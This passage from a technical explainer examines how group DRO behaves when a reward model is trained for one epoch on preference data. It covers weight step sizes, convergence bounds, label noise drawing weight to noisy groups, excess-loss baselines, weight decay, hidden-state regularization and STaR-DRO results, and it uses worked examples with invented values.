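2. The finished model's loss on those same pairs.
3. The finished model's loss on held-out pairs that share no prompts, answers or originals with the training data.

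The gap between the second and third losses is the group's generalization gap, so it measures memorization. The gap between the first and third shows whether the losses on first draws were honest. Comparing the first loss only with the second would be misleading, because the model may have gone on improving in general after it trained on those pairs. These invented values illustrate the main patterns:

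| Late pre-update loss | Same pairs afterwards | Held-out loss | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 | Little memorization |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | Memorization from one exposure, with honest group weights |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.90 | Related pairs in the training data, with misleading group weights |
| 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.69 | A group the model has not learned, or labels close to random |

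Equal sampling complicates the check for a rare group. In the example with 2,000 small-group pairs, nearly all of them have been drawn well before the last tenth of the epoch, so that last tenth contains almost no first draws. In that case, the program should record each loss and how many times it has already drawn that pair. If the loss on repeats falls far below the held-out loss at the same point in training, losses on memorized pairs are setting the group's weight.

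The held-out set needs enough pairs from the small group. If losses within a group have a standard deviation of 0.6, an average over 50 pairs has a standard error of about 0.08, which is small enough to detect the third pattern but not a gap of 0.05. Gaps between groups can be much larger than that. In one Waterbirds model that Sagawa and colleagues trained with group DRO and a strong L2 penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test for the smallest group and by only 1.0 point for the largest.

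## What other failures can group DRO have in a single epoch?

A single pass over unrelated pairs keeps each group's loss informative but limits how often the group weights can change. Because the loss stays well above zero, group DRO responds to all of it, including the part that no model could remove because it comes from wrong or disputed labels.

### Group weights that hardly move

Suppose training measures every group's loss at each step and the weights start equal. After T steps, the weights of any two groups satisfy

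log(weight ratio) = step size × T × average loss gap.

Take 64,000 preference pairs in batches of 64, so that one epoch has 1,000 steps, and let the losses of two groups differ by 0.2 on average. The step size for the weights then decides almost everything:

| Step size | Weight ratio after one epoch | Weight of the worse group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.02 | 0.505 |
| 0.001 | 1.22 | 0.55 |
| 0.01 | 7.4 | 0.88 |
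| 0.1 | about 485 million | almost 1 |

At 0.001, group DRO is nearly the same as training with equal group weights. At 0.01, the ratio takes about 350 steps, a third of the epoch, to reach 2.

The ratio depends on the number of steps rather than the number of epochs. With batches of 512, the same epoch has 125 steps, and a step size of 0.01 gives a ratio of only 1.28. Enlarging the batches to speed up training therefore weakens group DRO unless the step size grows to match.

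This may explain part of the 2019 results. The one-epoch Waterbirds run had 38 updates. If its step size was 0.01, even a constant loss gap of 1 would have given a ratio of only 1.5, so nearly all of group DRO's gain there must have come from equal sampling. The three-epoch MultiNLI run had about 19,300 updates, enough for a gap of 0.02 to produce a ratio of 48.

Step sizes from other projects are a poor guide, because the right value depends on the scale of the losses as well as the number of steps. *Not Safe for All* (2026), a study of how safety filters for image generators treat different dialects of English, used 0.01 for a small text classifier. *CTC-DRO*, a study of speech recognition, tried 0.001 and 0.0001, but it summed the losses over about 50 seconds of audio, so each update was much larger than the step size alone suggests.

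### Rare groups that are missing from batches

The calculation assumes that every batch contains every group. If a group is absent and gets no update, its weight stays the same while the others grow, so its share of the total weight falls.

Group DRO can give the worst group too little weight if that group is missing from most batches. Suppose a group with 0.5% of the pairs has an average loss of 0.6, and the rest of the data has a loss of 0.4. Only 27% of randomly drawn batches of 64 contain the rare group, so its loss averages about 0.165 per step when missing batches count as zero, compared with 0.4 for the rest. With a step size of 0.01, its weight after 1,000 steps is about a tenth of the other group's. *STaR-DRO* (2026), which adapts group DRO to fine-tuning language models and smooths the group weights, lists absent and barely represented groups among group DRO's practical problems.

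*CTC-DRO* avoids the bias by updating the group weights only after at least one batch from every group, so it updates them less often. *Not Safe for All* samples its 12 groups equally. Its batches have 16 examples, so any one group is still absent from about a quarter of them, but this affects all groups alike. In preference data, equal sampling would repeat rare pairs, which a single epoch was supposed to prevent.

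### What the convergence bound guarantees

Sagawa and colleagues' convergence guarantee for convex losses is weak over the few steps of a single epoch. With four groups, 1,000 steps, and the parameters, slope and loss each bounded by one, it allows an expected worst-group loss about 1.24 above the best possible. Guessing gives a loss of 0.69, so the guarantee does not rule out a model worse than guessing.

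The bound contains the number of groups, m, as a factor because the algorithm draws one group at a time. Each group comes up with probability 1/m, so the proof multiplies its loss by m to make a single draw representative on average, and these larger estimates loosen the bound. *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) removes the factor by drawing one example from every group at each step. Its bound for the same case is 0.31. Each step uses four examples, but bringing the bound down to 0.1 takes about 38,000 examples in total, compared with 153,000 for the original method.

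Their version is closer to reward model training, where a batch usually contains several groups, but it assumes losses between 0 and 1, and the Bradley-Terry loss can exceed 1. It also sets the step size for the weights in proportion to 1/√T, which gives about 0.036 here. At that step size, a loss gap of 0.2 between two groups produces a weight ratio of about 1,300 in 1,000 steps, so the theory does not support very small step sizes in a short run.

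*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries* (Bai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) covers the cases between sampling one group per step and sampling all m. If each step samples r groups, the paper's bound after T steps is proportional to √(m log m / (r × T)), so sampling two groups per step instead of one lowers it by a factor of √2. However, the algorithm has to choose which groups to sample, which a shuffled dataset does not allow.

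A loose bound means only that the theory doesn't guarantee a good result for a run of this length, and an actual run may still end far below the bound. How the bound scales is more useful. Taking four times as many steps halves it, while splitting the data into twice as many groups more than doubles the original version.

### Groups with unequal numbers of examples

An epoch without repetition has a fixed number of examples from each group, a case that Zhang and colleagues also analysed. If 62,000 of the 64,000 pairs come from a large group and 2,000 from a small one, the simplest method takes one pair from each group at each of 2,000 steps and leaves 60,000 pairs unused.

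Training can instead use all the data by taking 62,000 steps, with a large-group pair at every step and a small-group pair at one step in 31 on average. Each small-group loss must then be multiplied by 31 to keep the estimates unbiased. These rare but large updates add so much noise that the guarantee is about 5.6 times weaker than if the 60,000 pairs had gone unused.

Leaving out the multiplication removes the noise but changes the objective. The small group's loss then counts for only 1/31 of its value, so a loss of 0.6 affects the group weights as if it were 0.019. Zhang and colleagues prove that this can still work well if one model achieves a small loss on every group, but noisy preference labels make that impossible. If the best achievable loss on the large group is 0.5, the bound on the small group's loss is at least 31 × 0.5 = 15.5, which is too large to be useful.

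Their other method gives every step the same mix of groups. In this example, it takes 1,000 steps, each with 62 pairs from the large group and 2 from the small one, and never repeats a pair. The guarantee for each group is nearly as good as its number of examples allows. But to obtain that guarantee, Zhang and colleagues weight the large group's loss about five times as heavily as the small group's, because they want to use all the data well rather than protect the worst group. A developer could keep the fixed mix, which ensures that every step includes both groups, without adopting that weighting.

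### Noisy labels attract the weight

Suppose annotators pick the worse answer in 30% of the pairs about creative writing and in 10% of the pairs about arithmetic. Even a perfect model cannot know which labels are wrong. The best it can do is to give the better answer a probability of 70% in the first group and 90% in the second, so its irreducible losses are

−0.7 × log 0.7 − 0.3 × log 0.3 = 0.61 and −0.9 × log 0.9 − 0.1 × log 0.1 = 0.33.

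Because this gap of 0.29 never closes, group DRO with a step size of 0.01 puts about 95% of the weight on creative writing after 1,000 steps, even though the model has nothing left to learn there.

A network trained until it fits all its data also memorizes the wrong labels, so the gap in loss between groups disappears and the group weights stop changing. Short training avoids that memorization, but it also lets label noise influence the group weights. This is a real risk for preference data, since Anthropic's researchers agreed with crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons. Other kinds of distributionally robust training share this weakness. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) note in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* that some provably give extreme examples more weight.

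If the model really were perfect, the extra weight would do no harm, because the average slope of the loss in each group would be zero. The harm comes when the groups have to share parameters, or when the cleaner group still has something to learn. For a simple case, let the better answer lead by the same amount θ in every pair of both groups, and let the groups be equally large. The three objectives then choose different values of θ:

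| Objective | θ | Loss, 30% noise | Loss, 10% noise | Largest excess over irreducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 0.85 | 0.611 | 0.441 | 0.116 |
| ERM | 1.39 | 0.639 | 0.362 | 0.037 |
| Smallest worst excess | 1.43 | 0.643 | 0.358 | 0.033 |

Group DRO fits the noisy group exactly and leaves the model much too unsure about the clean one. Here only the model's confidence is wrong, since every positive θ ranks the answers in the same order. In a reward model with many features, the noisy group would also affect which features gain weight.

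When groups depend on the label, as length groups do, label noise that is even across the dataset can be uneven across groups. Suppose the longer answer is truly better in 60% of pairs and a random 10% of labels are wrong. The labels then favour the longer answer in 58% of pairs, the same share as in the test data of Zhao and colleagues. But about 14% of the labels are wrong in the group where the shorter answer is preferred, compared with 7% in the other group, because wrong labels move more pairs from the larger group into the smaller one than the reverse. A model that always gives the truly better answer a 90% probability has a loss of 0.42 on the smaller group and 0.26 on the larger one. In the invented dataset with 900 and 100 pairs, the same error rate could produce the entire small group, and group DRO would then put most of its weight on mislabelled pairs.

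### Subtracting a baseline from each group's loss

One remedy is to subtract an estimate of each group's irreducible loss from its loss and compare only the remainder, the excess loss. Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, introduced such a baseline for language models, as part of a method that protects against unfavourable mixtures of topics and is closely related to group DRO. They estimated each topic's baseline with a simple model that predicts each word from the previous one. The estimates can all be too high by the same amount without changing the weights, which depend only on the differences between groups.

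The training data mixed restaurant reviews and news. Without the baseline, training focused almost entirely on news, which is harder to predict, and the model did poorly on reviews. With the baseline, when reviews made up 10% of the data, the model's perplexity on reviews (a measure of how badly it predicts the text) was 5.5 points lower than after ordinary training.

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, made this a general principle. They define regret on a group as the model's loss minus the lowest loss that any available model achieves on that group, and they minimize the largest regret. In their example, the task is to estimate the averages of two groups of numbers with a single value, either 0.3 or 0.6, under squared error. The first group contains only 0.1, and the second is an even mix of zeros and ones. The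 worst-group loss is 0.29 for 0.3 and 0.26 for 0.6, so distributionally robust optimization picks 0.6. But nearly all of that loss is noise in the second group. The largest regret is 0.03 for 0.3 and 0.21 for 0.6, so minimizing it picks 0.3, which is closer to the two averages, 0.1 and 0.5, taken together.

The best-known later use of group DRO is in language model pretraining. *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) first trained a reference model with 280 million parameters normally. It then trained a second model of the same size with group DRO on 22 kinds of text, using that model's loss minus the reference model's loss. The group weights, averaged over 200,000 steps, became the data mixture for an ordinary model with 8 billion parameters. This mixture raised average accuracy on five question-answering and text-completion tasks by 6.5 points over the default mixture. The group weights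 clearly moved, as one collection of web pages started with an equal share of about 5% and averaged 61% over training.

That movement needed a step size of 1, a hundred times the 0.01 in the example. Subtracting a baseline to correct for noise can make the weights change even more slowly, because it makes the losses smaller and often brings them closer together. If the gap in excess loss is only 0.02, a step size of 0.01 gives a weight ratio of 1.22 after 1,000 steps.

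### Why the baseline is hard to estimate

Irreducible loss can't be observed directly, so each group's baseline is an estimate. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) proves that, when the estimates come from a separate model for each group, the final error bound grows by up to twice the largest baseline error. The effect of a small error also builds up over a run. If one group's baseline is 0.1 too high and another's is 0.1 too low, this creates a false gap of 0.2 between them, enough for a weight ratio of 7.4 in the example at the start. A rare group may have too few held-out pairs to rule out an error of that size.

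The choice of reference model also matters. When Xie and colleagues used a model with 1 billion parameters to set the weights, a different collection of web text gained the most weight. They suggest that several quite different mixtures may be locally optimal. For a reward model, the reference should not have been trained on the pairs used to compute the baseline, since memorized pairs would make the irreducible loss look too low.

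Xie and colleagues also replace each token's excess loss with zero if it is negative, because the group DRO update requires nonnegative losses. Suppose the two models have the same average loss, but their losses on each token differ by 0.2 in one direction or the other. The average excess loss is zero before the replacement and 0.1 after. Groups where the difference between the two models' losses varies more from token to token will therefore look worse than they are, which brings back some of the preference for noisy groups.

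Regret in the strict sense fails for length groups. A model that only has to handle pairs with a shorter preferred answer can reach almost zero loss by scoring shorter answers much higher, and the reverse rule works for the other group. Both baselines are then close to zero, so subtracting them changes almost nothing. A reference model trained on all the data avoids this because it can't follow both rules at once, but its loss may include the length bias that group DRO is meant to correct, in which case subtracting that loss would hide the bias.

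Agarwal and Zhang give an example where regret leads to a worse choice than raw loss. One model has losses of 0.5 and 0.9 on two groups, and another has losses of just over 0.5 and 0.4. The second is clearly better. But a third model has a loss of 0 on the first group and 1 on the other, which makes the second model's largest regret slightly higher than the first's.

*CTC-DRO* does not estimate the baseline, because the irreducible loss in speech recognition is too hard to measure. Standard group DRO gave Spanish a large weight because the Spanish recordings were long and produced high losses, even though Spanish was among the languages the model handled best. *CTC-DRO* instead divides each group's loss by the group's current weight plus a constant, so a group that already has a large weight gains more slowly. With the two noisy groups above and a constant of 0.1, the noisier group's weight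 would settle at 0.68 instead of climbing towards 1.

*Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning* (2026) instead subtracts a penalty of strength λ when the weights are unequal. The best weights are then proportional to exp(loss / λ). With λ = 0.5, the noise gap of 0.29 produces a weight ratio of at most 1.8, however long training lasts. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (Cao, 2026) allows a similar penalty and proves that an efficient algorithm can train a single-neuron model to within a constant factor of the best worst-group result, despite arbitrary label noise. Both the penalty and the smoothed update limit the damage from noise, but they also weaken the response to groups that need help, because they treat high loss the same way whether it comes from noise or a real weakness.

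### Noisy gradients from rare groups

A large weight on a rare group makes each update depend on very few pairs. If single-pair gradients are equally variable in all groups, a weighted batch is as noisy as an unweighted one of size

1 / (sum over groups of weight² / number of pairs in the batch).

In a batch with 62 large-group pairs and 2 small-group pairs, equal group weights reduce the effective batch size from 64 to about 8, and a weight of 0.88 on the small group reduces it to 2.6. With 32 pairs from each group, the effective batch size would be about 41 at the 0.88 weight, but each of the 2,000 small-group pairs would appear 16 times in the epoch.

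The group weights are less sensitive to noise because they add up losses over many steps. If the losses on individual pairs have a standard deviation of 0.6 and each batch has two small-group pairs, noise moves the logarithm of the weight ratio by about 0.13 over 1,000 steps at a step size of 0.01. A steady gap of 0.2 between the groups' average losses moves it by 2 over the same period.

Early in training, noise has had less time to average out. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), a paper on image classifiers, describes group DRO as highly sensitive to noisy minority examples at that stage, so it keeps the weights equal for the first few epochs. In a single epoch, a similar warm-up leaves fewer steps for the weights to adjust. If it takes 200 of the 1,000 steps, the ratio in the example reaches 5 instead of 7.4.

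Oren and colleagues also found training unstable when their method concentrated on a small part of the data. They limited this concentration, kept every topic's weight above a tenth of its natural share, and used running averages of the losses. With these changes, training reliably reached similar validation losses.

### The cost in average accuracy

When group DRO gives more weight to one group, it gives less to the others. In the short runs of 2019, it lowered average accuracy by up to 2.8 points. That loss can be reasonable in exchange for a large gain on the worst group, but if that group is worst only because its data is noisy, the other groups lose accuracy and no group improves.

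Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with 16 groups of coin flips. One coin is fair, and the others land heads between 86% and 100% of the time. The model predicts the same number between 0 and 1 for every flip, and the loss is the squared error. Group DRO chooses 0.5, which is the best prediction only for the fair coin. Minimizing the average of the five largest group losses instead gives 0.8, which raises the loss on the fair coin by 0.09 and lowers the average loss on the other fifteen by 0.168. Averaging the largest losses is useful only when there are many groups. With two length groups, averaging the two largest losses is the same as weighting the groups equally.

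The trade-off between groups may be smaller for large models, as it was when Anthropic made harmlessness comparisons count ten times as much in its reward models. In language model pretraining, Xie and colleagues found no trade-off. Their 8-billion-parameter model predicted all 22 kinds of text better than one trained on the default mixture, including the kinds whose share they had reduced. They suggest that very predictable and very unpredictable text both need few examples, and that training on the rest improves predictions for every kind. There is less room for such shared gains when the same feature predicts preference in one group and rejection in another, as length does.

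## Do the regularization fixes carry over?

In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues proposed three fixes for the overparameterization failure: early stopping, much stronger penalties on the parameters, and an adjustment for group size. Training a reward model for one epoch is already a form of early stopping, since it usually ends long before the model fits its data. The other two fixes add little in such a short run. The regularizers most likely to help come from later work on reward models, but the evidence for them mostly concerns average performance.

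### Strong penalties on the image tasks

An L2 penalty adds a coefficient λ times the sum of the squared parameters to the loss, which pulls every parameter towards zero. Sagawa and colleagues raised λ from its default of 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA, with these accuracies in percent:

| Dataset | λ | Worst-group training, ERM / group DRO | Average test, ERM / group DRO | Worst-group test, ERM / group DRO |
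|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.0 | 35.7 / 97.5 | 95.7 / 96.6 | 21.3 / 84.6 |
| CelebA | 0.1 | 40.4 / 93.4 | 95.8 / 93.5 | 37.8 / 86.7 |

Under the stronger penalty, group DRO's worst-group test accuracy was 7.7 points higher on Waterbirds and 45.6 points higher on CelebA than in the converged runs at the default penalty, while ERM's was 38.7 and 3.3 points lower. Neither method could fit every image under the stronger penalty, so the choice of objective mattered again. Group DRO also worked with badly chosen groups. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was still 78.9%.

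Even the strong penalties of 2019 would have done little in a single epoch. With plain gradient descent, each update shrinks a parameter by a fraction equal to the learning rate times λ, and the momentum setting of 0.9 multiplies the effect by about ten. If the strongly penalized runs lasted as long as the standard ones, the penalty alone would have shrunk a parameter by about 68% over 300 epochs of Waterbirds and 47% over 50 epochs of CelebA. In one epoch, the same settings would shrink it by about 0.4% on Waterbirds and 1.3% on CelebA.

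The amount of shrinkage is only a rough guide, because batch normalization cancels much of the effect of smaller parameters on a layer's output. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) trained image networks to the same final parameter size and found that their test error could still differ. They argue that in long training, a penalty keeps the loss from vanishing by stopping the parameters from growing. On their account, this keeps the updates noisy, and the noise steers the network towards better solutions. In a one-epoch reward model run, the loss stays well above zero even without a penalty.

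On MultiNLI, Sagawa and colleagues trained BERT with seven values of the penalty strength λ between 0.01 and 10, and worst-group accuracy was similar to or worse than with no penalty. At least some of these penalties must have been strong enough to affect BERT. Its learning rate started at 0.00002 and fell linearly, so over three epochs the smallest λ would shrink a parameter by about 0.2% and the largest by about 86%. A likely reason the penalty didn't help is that pulling a pretrained language model's parameters towards zero erases useful knowledge along with anything it has memorized.

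### Weight decay over 1,000 steps

Developers usually train language models with AdamW, an optimizer that replaces the L2 penalty with weight decay. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay*, write its update as

new parameter = (1 − ηλ) × old parameter − η × (scaled gradient),

where η is the learning rate and λ is now the decay coefficient. Scaling the gradient makes its typical size about 1, so each step moves a parameter by roughly η.

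A λ of 0.1 is typical in language model training, according to *Straight to Zero* (2025), a paper on learning rates. With η = 0.00001 and 1,000 steps, decay multiplies each parameter by

(1 − 0.000001)^1000 ≈ 0.999,

a reduction of 0.1%. For a parameter of 0.02, that is a change of 0.00002. The gradient steps could move the same parameter by up to 0.01 if they all pointed the same way, which is 500 times as far. If the learning rate falls to zero during the run, the decay is weaker still.

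Wang and Aitchison describe AdamW's parameters as a moving average of past updates, with a timescale of 1/(ηλ) steps. In this example the timescale is a million steps, or 1,000 times the length of the run. They found that the best timescale, measured in epochs, stays roughly constant as datasets grow, so smaller datasets need a larger λ. Matching the timescale to a 1,000-step epoch would take λ = 100. But they studied networks trained from scratch, which lose nothing when their starting values fade. A reward model's starting values hold everything the language model has learned, and λ = 100 would shrink them by 63%.

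The same coefficient of 0.1 can be almost harmless or ruinous, depending on whether the optimizer applies it as weight decay or as an L2 penalty. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that Adam scales an L2 penalty along with the gradient, so parameters with large or variable gradients get less regularization. The scaling can also make the penalty far too strong. If the penalty's gradient is much larger than the loss gradient, every step moves the parameter towards zero by about the learning rate η, and a parameter of 0.02 could lose half its value in 1,000 steps.

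Weight decay also does little to prevent overfitting in single-pass training at much higher learning rates. D'Angelo and colleagues found that it did not regularize language models trained for nearly one epoch with Adam, and only changed the effective learning rate. They also trained image networks with the same total compute on datasets of different sizes, from about 500 passes over the smallest to one pass over the largest. In the single-pass run, the generalization gap vanished, and weight decay only sped up training and slightly improved accuracy. They measured average performance, but any group whose examples do not repeat should also have little generalization gap for weight decay to reduce.

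Weight decay may matter more before reward model training than during it. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) studies how the decay used in pretraining affects a model's ability to learn from later fine-tuning. The base model's developer usually sets that decay.

### Pulling towards the pretrained parameters

A penalty can instead apply to each parameter's distance from its pretrained value. A decoupled version subtracts ηλ times that distance at every step, and it is just as weak at the usual setting. If all the gradient steps are equal, a λ of 0.1 reduces the final parameters' distance from their pretrained values by only 0.05%.

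A developer can make this penalty much stronger without destroying the base model, because it does not shrink the pretrained values. At λ = 100, the parameters end up 63% as far from those values as they would without the penalty. With steady updates, the result is close to training with a lower learning rate, except that late updates count more than early ones.

Distance penalties also favour features that many pairs share. Suppose 50 pairs in a small group each need their lead raised by 2. If one shared feature with a difference of 1 can do this, its parameter has to move by 2, and the squared distance is 4. Memorizing the pairs through 50 separate features, each also with a difference of 1, takes a squared distance of 50 × 2² = 200. For a group of two pairs, the squared distances are 4 and 8, so the penalty discourages memorization least in the smallest groups. It also discourages memorization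 less when the shared feature's difference is small, because its parameter then has to move further.

### Preserving the hidden states

The layer that produces a reward model's score normally starts with random parameters, and early updates computed through it can damage the pretrained features underneath. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, try to limit this damage. They keep the layer that predicts text and train it alongside the score layer, with both reading the same hidden states, the internal values the language model computes. The total loss is

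(1 − α) × Bradley-Terry loss + α × text-generation loss.

In the recommended version, the second term rewards the model for assigning a high probability to the preferred answer, and α is 0.01, or 0.001 with a simpler score layer. Unlike weight decay, this term enters the gradient before Adam scales it, so a small learning rate does not weaken the term relative to the main loss. It is therefore a more plausible regularizer than weight decay for a short run.

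Yang and colleagues compared three kinds of reward model. One kept the pretrained layers fixed, one used ordinary training and one used their method. Each cell gives accuracy in percent on new pairs from the training source, then on HHH-Alignment, a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness:

| Training pairs | Fixed pretrained layers | Ordinary training | Hidden-state regularization |
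|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 62.2 / 68.8 | 66.1 / 65.1 | 69.0 / 71.9 |
| 40,000 | 63.9 / 68.6 | 68.8 / 70.3 | 71.5 / 78.7 |
| 400,000 | 63.8 / 66.4 | 72.1 / 73.4 | 73.2 / 79.8 |

With 8,000 pairs, ordinary training did worse on the separate test than freezing the pretrained layers. With 400,000 pairs it did much better, so staying very close to the pretrained model works well only when data are scarce. Hidden-state regularization did best in every comparison. It also held up when 25% of the labels were flipped at random, while other reward models overfitted badly. This robustness to label noise matters for group DRO, which tends to put weight on noisy groups.

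Most of their runs lasted two epochs, but one fully fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model for a single epoch. That model scored 87.0 on RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs, compared with 84.7 for an existing reward model with the same base model and training data. It scored higher on reasoning (92.3 vs. 86.4) and on Chat-Hard, the weakest category (67.8 vs. 65.1), but lower on ordinary chat (98.6 vs. 99.4). This is the most direct evidence that a regularizer can help in one epoch, although another team trained the comparison model and may have used different settings.

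The categories describe test questions, not groups of training pairs, so the results do not show whether the method helps a group that a shortcut has hurt. A text-generation term could even preserve a bias, because if most preferred answers are long, training the model to generate them keeps the features of long answers prominent. Yang and colleagues trained on the average loss, so it is also unknown how the method would work with group DRO.

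Later work has built on the method. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) uses it to train a reward model, then adds a new regularizer to the language model that learns from the rewards. *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* (2025) argues that such methods remain limited because each label covers a whole answer, so it regularizes the scores within an answer. Both papers aim for better generalization to new answers, which doesn't require the reward model to do equally well on different groups.

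### Low-rank adapters and dropout

Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adapters (LoRA), which keep each pretrained weight matrix fixed and add the product of two narrow matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, the adapter has about 131,000 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the original. Ordinary weight decay on an adapter acts much like the distance penalty, because shrinking the adapter towards zero brings the model back towards its pretrained state.

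Adapters probably slow memorization, but they do not rule it out. Yang and colleagues trained their adapter models for two epochs because validation results were still improving in the second. They limited full fine-tuning to one epoch because they considered it more prone to overfitting. But adapters on many matrices together have millions of parameters, more than enough to memorize a few hundred distinctive pairs.

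Dropout has less support as a fix. BERT's default dropout did not prevent the failure in the 2019 experiments, and dropout did not help in Byrd and Lipton's either. Yang and colleagues used a dropout rate of 0.05 in their adapters but did not report varying it. In a single epoch, dropout also adds noise to the losses that set the group weights and can make those losses slightly too high.

### Adjusting for group size

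The adjustment by Sagawa and colleagues targets differences in the generalization gap between groups. Since small groups tend to have larger gaps, they estimated each gap from group size alone and minimized the largest value of

training loss on group g + C / √n(g),

where n(g) is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant they tuned between 0 and 5.

The added term changes which group counts as worst, but leaves the gradient of each group's loss unchanged. On Waterbirds the best value of C was 2, which adds 0.267 to the loss of the smallest group (56 images) and 0.034 to that of the largest (3,498 images). The two groups therefore count as equal when the smallest group's training loss is 0.233 lower than the largest group's.

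With strong L2 penalties, the adjustment raised worst-group test accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. Average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7% on Waterbirds and hardly changed on CelebA. Waterbirds, where the generalization gaps differed more between groups, had the larger worst-group gain. At C = 4 on Waterbirds, the adjustment overcompensated and the larger groups did worse. Sagawa and colleagues did not try it on MultiNLI.

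In a single pass over unrelated pairs, the adjustment is mostly unnecessary, because the losses that set the group weights are already unbiased estimates of held-out loss. Adding an estimated generalization gap to them distorts the weights. In the earlier example with 62,000 pairs in one group and 2,000 in the other, C = 2 adds about 0.037 more to the small group's loss than to the large group's. Over 1,000 steps with a step size of 0.01, this makes the small group's weight 1.44 times the large group's, even if the model does equally well on both. With C = 5, the ratio would be 2.5.

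A developer might still want a modest adjustment as a margin for uncertainty, because a small group's average loss is a noisy estimate. The adjustment also serves its original purpose again if equal sampling repeats the small group many times within the epoch, which may be why Sagawa and colleagues found that it also helped under early stopping.

### STaR-DRO and the drop on smaller models

*STaR-DRO* tested group DRO on modern language models, though on an information-extraction task. The models read sentences from messages between patients and clinicians, labelled what each sentence was doing, and copied out the supporting words. The nine main labels, called codes, served as the groups. The training set had only 1,268 sentences. Training ran for three epochs with rank-16 adapters and a batch size of 3, and the group weights changed only in the second and third epochs.

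The F1 score combines precision, the share of predicted labels that are correct, with recall, the share of true labels that the model finds. On the nine codes, the F1 scores were:

| Llama model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Standard group DRO | STaR-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 77.86 | 75.91 | 77.78 |
| 3B | 78.85 | 76.74 | 79.98 |
| 8B | 78.61 | 76.94 | 79.77 |
| 70B | 79.24 | 80.02 | 81.47 |

Standard group DRO lowered the scores of the three smaller models by about two points each and raised the score of the largest. Memorization does not explain the lower scores well, even though every sentence had already appeared once before reweighting began. Memorizing the training sentences should have raised validation loss, but on the 3B model, standard group DRO reduced the average validation loss across groups from 0.328 to 0.301, with similar reductions for rare and frequent groups. The 70B model's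 score also rose, although it has the most capacity to memorize.

Unstable weights are a better candidate explanation. A batch of three sentences seldom covers all nine groups, so each weight update is based on very little data. *STaR-DRO* replaces the raw losses with moving averages and lets the weight of easy groups fall to exactly zero. It then turns the weights into bounded multipliers, which are 1 for ordinary groups and higher for hard ones. With the full method, the 3B model scored 1.13 points above ordinary fine-tuning. It scored only 0.07 above without the moving averages, and 0.55 below without the bounded multipliers. These tests remove parts of the new method, so they are indirect evidence about why standard group DRO failed.

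The validation loss may also be a poor guide to the F1 score. It covers every token the model writes, including punctuation and copied text, so it can fall while decisions about labels get worse. On the smaller models, recall fell by 2.4 to 3.4 points, compared with 1.0 to 1.5 for precision. It is unclear from the results why these models missed more labels.

It is also unclear whether *STaR-DRO* protects rare groups. In its default setting on the 3B model, the two most common groups ended with the most weight, about 0.245 each. This may have been appropriate, since frequent groups had higher losses after ordinary fine-tuning. But the update raises a group's weight only when the group appears in a batch, which also favours common groups.

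The same study compared weight decay of 0.1 and 0.01 on the 3B model. The stronger setting lowered validation loss in all nine groups, by 0.016 to 0.068, and narrowed the range of group losses from about 0.12 to 0.08. The learning rate was 20 times higher than in the earlier example, but it fell along a cosine curve, so over the whole run decay shrank the adapter parameters by only about 1.3% at the stronger setting and 0.13% at the weaker one. Such a small difference seems unlikely to explain so large a change in loss, so the result does not necessarily contradict the argument that decay has almost no effect. Variation between runs may have contributed. The comparison also covered only *STaR-DRO*, so it cannot show whether stronger decay would have prevented standard group DRO from failing or helped ordinary fine-tuning just as much.

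For a one-epoch reward model, the bounded multipliers and moving averages are more relevant than the decay setting, because they address noisy weights rather than memorization. The delayed start can't be used as is, because there is no second epoch to start in.

### What stopping sooner would cost

If one epoch already counts as early stopping, a developer could stop even earlier, partway through the epoch. Yang and colleagues' tests with different amounts of data give a rough idea of how much accuracy this would lose. Reducing the training set from 400,000 to 40,000 pairs lowered an ordinary reward model's accuracy from 72.1% to 68.8%, or about one point each time the data halved. On RewardBench, the drop was 3.7 points for a 2-billion-parameter model and 8.1 for a 7-billion-parameter one. These runs each completed two epochs, so they measure the effect of having less data rather than of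 stopping early. A run cut short would also miss the end of its learning rate schedule, and *Straight to Zero* argues that language models train best when the rate falls to zero.

Stopping early would probably hurt the harder group more than the average. In the StackExchange runs by Wang and colleagues, accuracy on pairs with a shorter preferred answer was still rising late in the epoch. The group weights would also have less time to adjust. In the earlier example, their ratio was only 2.7 after half an epoch, compared with 7.4 after a full one.

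Stopping sooner makes more sense when equal sampling repeats a rare group. In the example with 2,000 rare pairs among 100,000, stopping after 20,000 draws cuts the passes over the rare group from 25 to 5. But by then the model has seen only about a tenth of the large group, so ordinary shuffling is a better way to avoid the repetition.

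## What happened when group-robust objectives were trained on preference data?

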